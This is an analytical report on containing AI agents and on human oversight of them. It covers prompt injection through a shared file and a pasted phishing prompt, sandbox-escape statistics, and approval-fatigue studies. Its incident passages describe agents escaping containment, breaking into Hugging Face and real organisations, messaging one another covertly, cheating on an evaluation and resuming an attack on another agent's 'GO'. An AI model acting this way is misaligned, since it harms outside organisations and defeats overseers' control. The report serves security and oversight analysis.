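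Another failure involved Cowork's list of approved network destinations. The list had to include Anthropic's API because Cowork can't work without it, but the API also accepts file uploads to any Anthropic account. An outside party showed that hidden instructions in a shared file could make Claude upload the user's other files to an attacker's account. The network check allowed the upload because the API was on the list.

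The engineers had thought of the list as places that Claude could safely contact. Anthropic now regards each entry as permission to use every function at that address. Like the credential that allowed email to anyone instead of only to Alice, the list allowed much more than the engineers intended. Anthropic added a check inside the virtual machine that rejects any request without the machine's own session token.

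Cowork's failure was in a network filter that Anthropic had written itself. The established components, such as the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines), held up in all three products. Anthropic advises other companies to be wary of custom components, since attackers have been testing the standard ones for years. This advice is sensible, but it reflects one company's experience over about two years. In July 2026, *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported a further failure, in which researchers got Cowork to reach Mac files outside its limits, and said that Anthropic had only partly mitigated the problem.

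Anthropic expects saved data to cause more security problems. Deleting a container after each session also deletes any instruction injected into it. But agents increasingly keep notes, memories and working folders between sessions, and an instruction injected into any of these will return every time the agent starts.

### Harmful instructions from a legitimate user

In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tested whether an attacker could reach Claude through one of the company's employees. The researcher emailed a colleague to ask for help with a task and included a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt read like routine setup instructions, but one step had Claude send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. The employee ran it. Anthropic then repeated the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the credentials in 24 of those runs.

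Model-level defences against prompt injection look for a difference between what the user wants and what the agent is doing. Here the user had entered the instruction herself, so there was no difference to find. Anthropic says a human contractor given the same script would have done the same thing. Auto mode's ban on sending out secrets, which users cannot override, might catch some of these attempts, but a classifier can also miss them. Blocking unapproved network traffic or keeping the credentials file out of Claude's reach would have stopped the transfer regardless of anyone's intent.

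The exercise shows a limit of benchmark scores. On a Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, and 5–6% of the time when attackers could adapt over 100 attempts. These rates are impressively low, but they are weak evidence of how the model would handle an attack in which a trusted person passes on the instruction.

Afterwards, employees discussed the prompt in Slack until someone pointed out that several of Anthropic's internal agents read Slack. The company added a distinctive piece of text to the thread so that it would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

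A company's agent is attractive to an intruder, as Tymshare's compiler was to its customer, because it has authority that the intruder lacks. Once the intruder can steer the agent, a boundary around the company's network does little good, and only limits on the agent itself still matter.

### What isolation hides from security staff

Many companies install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on staff computers to watch for suspicious behaviour, such as a program that suddenly opens thousands of files. When large customers tested Cowork, their security teams asked why this software couldn't inspect what Claude was doing. Claude ran in a virtual machine to isolate it from the rest of the computer, and that isolation also prevented the security software from monitoring it.

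Anthropic lets administrators retrieve logs of Cowork's activity only after the fact, so a security team relying on them might not learn that Claude had begun copying customer files until someone next collected the logs. Some companies also have compliance rules that depend on monitoring every machine. Claude Code's lighter sandbox should cause fewer problems because its commands run as ordinary programs on the developer's computer.

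Logs can also fail to reveal an attack. If a poisoned web page leads an agent to send a file through an approved connection, the log will show only a successful, authorised request. Anthropic therefore prefers to inspect the results of tool calls before they reach the model, although this adds some delay and doesn't catch everything.

### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

AI companies test how well their models can hack by having them attack simulated systems, usually with some of the normal safeguards turned off. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left one of these tests and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model.

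The agents' sandboxes had no internet access, but some tasks needed extra software. OpenAI therefore let the sandboxes connect to an internal service that supplied software packages and could itself reach the internet. The agents found previously unknown flaws in the service and made it send requests on their behalf. They also used it to leave one another messages, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately.

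| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message on the package service |
| Late May | An internal team notices an agent using the messages and reaching the internet |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but staff decide that the test need not stop |
| 4 July | Heavy traffic from the agents crashes the service |
| 8 July | OpenAI finishes rebuilding the service, and agents regain internet access the same day |
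| 11–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers |
| 19 July | Agents gain administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster, and another alert leads to an investigation |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) is the source for the June alert. OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, is more critical, pointing out in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026) that OpenAI rebuilt the service without fixing a flaw in its Linux kernel that had been public for weeks.

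The package service failed in much the same way as Cowork's approved address. OpenAI had allowed a connection for one purpose, and the service at the other end could do more. But this service was an established commercial product, so following Anthropic's advice to prefer well-tested components wouldn't have been enough.

The agents were trying to cheat on their test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages during the break-in. Most agents already had the answer they needed, but they had read a public description of the test which suggested that the answer alone wouldn't count. In OpenAI's version it did count, so the break-in didn't improve the agents' scores.

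Training had evidently given these agents some restraint, but a message from another agent could undo it. Some refused to take part, and one wrote that the activity was "clearly unethical". Another stopped because it had no authorisation to attack an outside company, then resumed when a different agent posted "GO".

### How Anthropic's agents reached the internet

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.

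A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside partner that built the test environments, had left them connected to the internet, so Claude didn't have to break out. Anthropic had told Claude in its prompt that it was in a simulation with no internet access. Claude therefore treated the real systems it found as part of the exercise and got into them with basic techniques such as guessing weak passwords.

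Three models were involved, and they responded differently to signs that their targets were real:

| Model | Response |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Recognised that the company was real in all four runs, and continued the attack |
| Mythos 5 | Noted that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, then concluded that it was in a simulation |
| A newer internal research model | Concluded that its target was real, and stopped |

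The order is encouraging, but Anthropic warns against reading much into three incidents that weren't a controlled comparison. Even the newest model compromised a company's application before it stopped. In the Mythos 5 case, Claude published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems within about an hour. The two organisations that Anthropic initially reached hadn't noticed the intrusions.

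In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in records that its first search had overlooked. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then scanned about 481 million records and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. Anthropic found no further cases as serious as those four.

Anthropic describes the first three incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's training. The main lesson for access control is that writing "You have no internet access" in a prompt doesn't block access. Here the sentence also did harm, because it gave Claude a reason to treat real companies as fictional. Someone could have discovered the mistake by trying to open a website from inside the environment before the tests began.

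Results were better in tests that ran inside Anthropic's own sandbox software. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports no case in which a model broke through the sandbox to reach outside resources. Models exploited several configuration mistakes, but none of these led to a compromise beyond the sandbox.

### OpenAI's new containment, and another escape

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), the company first responded by pausing reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. During the pause, it began redesigning its research network so that one compromised program or service wouldn't be enough to give an agent internet access. It also removed shared services that might be vulnerable, cut back permanent privileges, and extended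 its automated monitoring, which uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

On 20 September, a research model escaped containment again. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that the model found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, and that OpenAI's kill switch then failed. According to Green, the model used the gap to contact a chatbot outside the company. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

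OpenAI then had its strongest models attack the new boundaries. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October, lists what they found, including escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and ways to communicate between tasks that should have been isolated. The escapes show that even a virtual machine, the strongest of Anthropic's three designs, may not contain the most capable models.

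OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the company's safeguards as of November. Frontier training now runs with no live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models keep testing the containment. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI reviews a model before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. The news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) adds that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

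OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run. OpenAI describes full safety cases, like those used in aviation, as an aspiration.

Most companies can't copy the central measure of keeping the model offline. A model in training can work that way, but an accounts agent has to reach the payment system, and an agent that answers customers has to send them messages. Each of these connections leads to an approved destination that may offer more functions than the company realises.

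### How often agents use a gap

Agents may also leave a weak sandbox when nobody has asked them to hack anything. O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, gave Claude models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, each with something outside it that would help with the task. Recent models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but once outside, they misbehaved much less often than earlier models.

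Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, covers Anthropic's results from tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox. They count how often a model used credentials or files from outside:

| Model | Scenarios in which it used outside credentials or files |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

This is a big improvement within a few months, and it came from changes to the models, not to the sandbox. But suspicion of being in a test also appeared more often in Mythos 5.2's output than in that of other recent Claude models. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict, since a model may act more carefully when it appears to be in a test.

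Fairly simple measures also reduced how often models reached outside the sandbox, by up to 96%. O'Rahilly and Kaviani described the sandbox and its rules to the model, gave it a way to report weaknesses, and tested auto mode as a further check. For a model that reaches outside in one case out of three, a 96% reduction would leave a rate of a little over 1%. Because a description of the rules is only a written policy, this is good evidence both that written policies are worth having and that they don't prevent every case.

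After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI found a similar effect in a test based on the same tasks. The model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's normal harness and instructions, neither of which the agents that broke into Hugging Face had.

### Boundaries that fail and still limit harm

These cases can be read as evidence that enforced boundaries deserve much less confidence than their supporters give them. OpenAI and Anthropic have more security expertise than nearly any company that will buy their agents, and both let agents onto the internet by mistake. A policy engine may apply its rules consistently, but only to requests that pass through it, and as models get better at finding flaws, they will find more ways around it. Anthropic partly agrees. It says newer models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding paths that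 nobody thought to block, and that some have escaped a sandbox simply to finish a task.

The phishing exercise supports the other reading, because training and classifiers had nothing to detect and a network block would have worked. Boundaries are also easier to repair. When Anthropic made Cowork reject other people's credentials, it closed that route regardless of how an attacker worded the instruction, whereas further training would only have made Claude less likely to comply.

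The incidents offer some support for this view. Anthropic's tests ran on infrastructure with no access to its customers' data, and OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected. The outer boundaries therefore limited the harm to Anthropic and OpenAI. They gave much less protection to Hugging Face, which lost some private data, and to the organisations that Claude broke into.

The second reading is stronger for most businesses, because their agents run under different conditions. OpenAI's agents had instructions to hack, reduced safeguards and enormous computing time. An invoice agent has none of these, and it is much more likely to cause harm through a forgotten credential or an approved connection that allows too much. PocketOS's agent deleted the company's database without having to defeat any boundary. Ordinary limits on files, credentials and destinations would prevent many failures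 of that kind, even if a frontier model that kept trying could eventually get past them.

That margin may shrink, since OpenAI expects other companies' models, including downloadable ones, to match the abilities of its escaped agents soon. A company can prepare by assuming that any one boundary will fail and checking what the agent could reach next. For example, an invoice agent that escaped its virtual machine would be on the clerk's computer, but it still couldn't pay anyone if a separate broker held the payment credentials and released them only for approved invoices.

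## What can people still oversee?

A broker that releases payment credentials only for approved invoices depends on the person who approves them. If that person approves invoices without reading them, the agent can pay a forged one without bypassing any controls. Many other safeguards also depend on a person's decision, so companies need to know which decisions people make well.

### Approving one action at a time

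Most of the evidence comes from coding agents. In May 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and that approval fatigue set in within weeks. In August, Anthropic reported a figure of 97%.

These rates don't prove that people were careless, because most prompts are probably for routine commands. If 97 out of 100 requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 97, while one who never reads them will approve all 100. To tell the two apart, someone has to insert a dangerous request and record whether people approve it.

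Anthropic ran this study with 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the prompt did no damage. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode's classifier.

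The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, while the classifier blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic's figures also show how far the two overlapped:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

In this test, a routine human check of the commands that the classifier allowed would have stopped only six more. The testers refused about 5% of those commands, compared with about 15% of the ones the classifier blocked.

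Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Some of this decline may occur because people who click quickly see more prompts, and so make up more of the later results. Fatigue can't fully explain the missed commands, because testers missed about five in six even early in a session.

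### Reasons to be cautious about the comparison

Anthropic published the study in the announcement that made auto mode the default, so it had a product decision to justify. The testers had no code or customers of their own to lose, so a developer working on her company's live database might read more carefully than they did.

The commands were also clearly dangerous, which favours a classifier. Auto mode's classifier did much worse in the test by Ji and colleagues, where permitted and forbidden targets were easy to confuse. A catch rate also doesn't count false alarms, so a reviewer who refused everything would score 100%. However, Anthropic's earlier tests suggest that its classifier rarely blocks harmless commands.

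Dangerous requests are probably rarer in ordinary work than in the study, so most careless approvals do no harm, and the 13.6% is a poor estimate of how often things go wrong. But if danger is rarer, people also have less reason to stay alert.

Anthropic tried to answer some of these doubts by examining real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

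These are percentages of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the safety systems flag the two kinds at different rates, the comparison could even reverse. The first two rows below are invented to illustrate this:

| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions (invented) | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged sessions (invented) | 500 | 2,000 |
| Share of flagged sessions with serious unrequested harm | 6.3% | 2.4% |
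| Harmful sessions found | About 32 | 48 |

Users also chose their own mode, so the people and tasks may have differed between modes. The production data is consistent with the tester study, but it can't establish that auto mode caused less harm.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. But in October it announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps for individual and team subscribers. The published tests covered only Claude Code, so they are weaker evidence about an agent that handles someone's email.

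### When people do better

People did much better in an independent experiment with a different design. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those unrequested actions.

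This is consistent with the 13.6% because the task was easier. The session required only about two and a half minutes of decisions, the prompts described each action in plain language, including the amount or recipient, and something questionable came up every few prompts. People also distinguished fairly well between actions. Of those who approved every action individually, 88% allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% allowed a public post saying that the user was travelling.

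AI agents often ask developers to approve commands without showing what the commands will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 reports, the prompt showed a command but not its effects on files. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains. In 80 reports, including some of those 31, users had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session.

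According to Anthropic's August announcement, 62% of Claude Code users had either bypassed permission checks or told Claude not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. If a company relies on its developers to approve an agent's commands, those commands may therefore run without approval.

Developers' own accounts are more mixed. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the permission questions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, while 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. About three-quarters said they paid closer attention to requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. These figures are self-reported, and people tend to overestimate how careful they are.

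*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues, from a model of reviewers who tire, that sending people more requests can make an agent less safe. Suppose an agent proposes 200 actions in a day, five of them dangerous. One filter sends a reviewer 20 actions, including four of the dangerous ones, and she is fresh enough to refuse three, so two dangerous actions get through. Another filter sends her all 200. By the end she is approving nearly everything, and she refuses only one of the five, so four get through. The paper's results come from simulations, so they show that this can happen but not how many requests a real person can handle.

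### Plans and interruptions

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, but only 3% of individual permission requests. A plan describes what the agent will try to achieve, which users usually know more about than the syntax of a command.

The difference is good evidence that people engage with plans but weaker evidence that they catch dangerous ones, since a developer might reject a plan because she prefers a different design. Nobody appears to have repeated the tester study with a dangerous step hidden in a plan, which would be a better test.

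Experienced users supervise differently from new ones. In data that Anthropic published in February, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. Yet interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among new users to about 9% among experienced ones. (A turn is one stretch of work between the user's message and the point where Claude stops.)

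Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from checking every step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but part of the increase may only reflect a change in how users reject commands. New users can refuse a command at the prompt, while those who have turned off the prompts have to interrupt Claude. Many interruptions are also unrelated to safety. In 17% of them, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7%, the user already had enough help to continue alone.

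People also seem to supervise agents less as tasks get harder. Among tool calls through Anthropic's public API, 87% of those on the simplest tasks appeared to involve a person in some way, compared with 67% on highly complex tasks. In its May account of containment, Anthropic conceded that users need enough technical skill and attention to notice trouble. It expects noticing trouble to become harder as agents write more ambitious commands and work in groups.

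### Why watching is difficult

Engineers faced this problem long before AI agents. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, examines what happens when a machine takes over a job and a person stays to supervise it.

One difficulty is that people stop paying attention when little happens. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people couldn't keep their attention on such a display for more than about half an hour. She concludes that an automatic alarm has to look for rare faults, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Managers sometimes make operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Approving an AI agent's request takes even less thought, since the reviewer only has to click a button.

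Besides being attentive, a supervisor has to know what correct behaviour looks like, and people learn that mostly by doing the work. Bainbridge worried that the first automated plants relied on supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that later generations wouldn't have those skills. Similarly, someone who has only ever supervised an agent that pays invoices may miss a strange invoice that a clerk who had paid them for ten years might spot immediately.

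Companies often automate a decision because a computer can make it faster or better than a person. The most serious problem is that a person then can't check each decision as it happens. Bainbridge argues that the supervisor can only judge at a "meta-level" whether the decisions are acceptable. Even that may be an "impossible task" if the company introduced the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough.

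This applies only partly to AI agents. Many agents do work that their supervisors understand well, so people can often judge the results even if they can't follow every step. Agents also act for people whose wishes they may not know. Wang and colleagues argue that no improvement in models will remove the need for people, because requests often leave out facts that only the user has. For example, a better classifier still can't account for a promise that nobody wrote down.

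Both arguments are reasons to use people's judgement where it can cover many actions at once. People can set an agent's boundaries, decide when to expand them, review its plans, read records of its work and step in when something goes wrong.

### Setting boundaries and expanding them

A person who sets a boundary makes one careful decision instead of hundreds of hurried ones, and can make it before the work starts, with time to consult whoever runs the affected system. To set it well, she needs to know what the agent's credentials allow and which systems it can reach through its connections. Crane didn't know what PocketOS's token allowed, so if asked, he might reasonably have agreed to let an agent use it.

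People may also avoid the decision. Yan let another group of participants choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four types of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the agent was already working.

In Yan's study, people who had set rules blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with nearly 60% for people asked to approve every action. Those who had set rules received 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18, but they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about, so fewer prompts didn't make them more careful. Having set the rules may have made them feel protected, though the study can't establish the reason. Yan also recruited some participants only for this group, so the comparison wasn't fully random.

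Expanding an agent's authority deserves more attention than an ordinary action because it affects everything the agent does afterwards. The person deciding should see exactly which new actions the change would allow. She also needs a way to refuse the whole approach. Salerno and colleagues point out that rejecting one command is different from ruling out what the agent is trying to achieve. If a user refuses a command to delete a folder, the agent may empty it instead.

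Permissions also tend to grow and then stay broad. Wang and colleagues found that only two of the 21 agent products they examined in April 2026 supported narrowing an agent's permissions. Any expansion should therefore have an expiry date. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since the user may just be tired.

None of this works unless software detects that an agent has reached its limit. Token Security, a security company, sponsored a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. In it, 38% of respondents said an action beyond an agent's scope requires human approval, 24% said it must be logged, and only 11% said they block it automatically. A log entry can help investigators afterwards, but it doesn't stop the action.

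### Reviewing plans and records

A reviewer can judge a plan only if it describes the effects that matter. The plan should specify, for example, whether customer records will go to an outside service, and the harness should enforce it. Even then, a plan offers little protection against actions the agent improvises. The deletion at PocketOS, for instance, probably wouldn't have appeared in any plan Crane reviewed beforehand.

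Records cover what actually happened. To be useful for oversight, a record has to connect an effect to the agent that caused it, the task it was doing and the person it was working for. For one payment by the invoice agent, it might contain:

```
Person:       clerk-114
Agent:        invoice-agent, running copy 7
Task:         Pay the invoices approved this morning
Authority:    Pay INV-2291, up to 480 EUR
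Effect:       480 EUR sent to the supplier's listed account
Confirmed by: Payment system
```

An auditor can use this record to compare the payment with the authority the agent was given. If the record left out the task, she would know that the agent was allowed to pay the supplier but not why it did. If the invoice agent had handed the job to another agent, the record would also need to include that step.

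The last line is needed because an agent's own account may be wrong, as it was at Replit. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 62.6% of respondents had doubted that an agent was doing what it claimed. One interviewee said of agents started by other agents that "you can't really perceive" what they are doing. The record of what an agent changed should therefore come from the affected system, and the agent shouldn't be able to edit it.

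An accurate record can still be hard to interpret. The deletion request at PocketOS, for example, identified the affected data only by an ID. Records also accumulate much faster than anyone can read them, so companies have to choose which ones to check, perhaps a random sample and every payment above a certain amount.

Many companies don't have such records. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports an October survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. In it, 70% said AI now decides and does things on its own at their organisations that a person would have had to approve the year before. While 84% said they had visibility into how AI systems access data and systems, only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes.

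Illumio, a security company, published the survey, which covered 10 markets (Lagonsin, 2026, *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls*). It sells products that limit what systems can reach, so it benefits if companies worry about this gap. The 70% figure also doesn't measure how important the delegated decisions were. Roughly three in ten organisations would let an agent change a production environment or run a security investigation with nobody checking its work.

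*Companies want autonomous IT operations but hesitate to let AI act alone* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports another survey, which seems to conflict with the previous result: 77% of companies hesitate to let AI act without human approval. Both results could be true, since a company may let AI make routine decisions but hesitate over larger ones.

Even the 49% may be too high, because respondents were rating their own systems. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey, 68% reported high confidence in their visibility into AI agents, yet 82% had discovered agents in the past year that they hadn't known about and so couldn't have audited.

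Most respondents to Illumio's survey agreed that limiting what AI can access matters more than predicting every threat. But when they named their two main controls, about a quarter chose explicitly defining what an agent may do, fewer than chose any other control. Illumio's Raghu Nandakumara told Zorz that companies plan to tighten access once they understand an agent better, but rarely do.

### Stepping in

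To intervene, someone must notice the problem, have the authority to act and be able to reach a control that works. That person may need to revoke the agent's access as well as stop it. An alert alone isn't enough. In June, for example, OpenAI staff received a warning about the company's agents and decided that the test didn't need to stop.

A person overseeing an agent also needs time to intervene. PocketOS's agent deleted the database within nine seconds, so even someone watching the screen would probably have been too late to stop it. A delay such as Railway's would help, but only with actions that the system can hold back or reverse.

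Taking over from an agent is difficult even when there is time. Bainbridge describes plant operators who arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who stops an agent halfway through moving a customer database also needs time to find out which records the agent has moved, whether customers are still changing the old copies, and whether it is safer to finish the move or reverse it. The agent's work should therefore have points where it can stop safely, and someone should practise taking over before an emergency.

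Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift to keep up their skills. An accounts department could similarly have clerks process some invoices themselves, though this would use up some of the time the agent was meant to save. She thought the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely get to practise.

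Bainbridge didn't expect people to help at all with failures that develop within seconds. She wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. If nobody could provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the process shouldn't be built. By that standard, a company that can't automatically block, delay or reverse the deletion of its customer records shouldn't give an agent access that would let it delete them.
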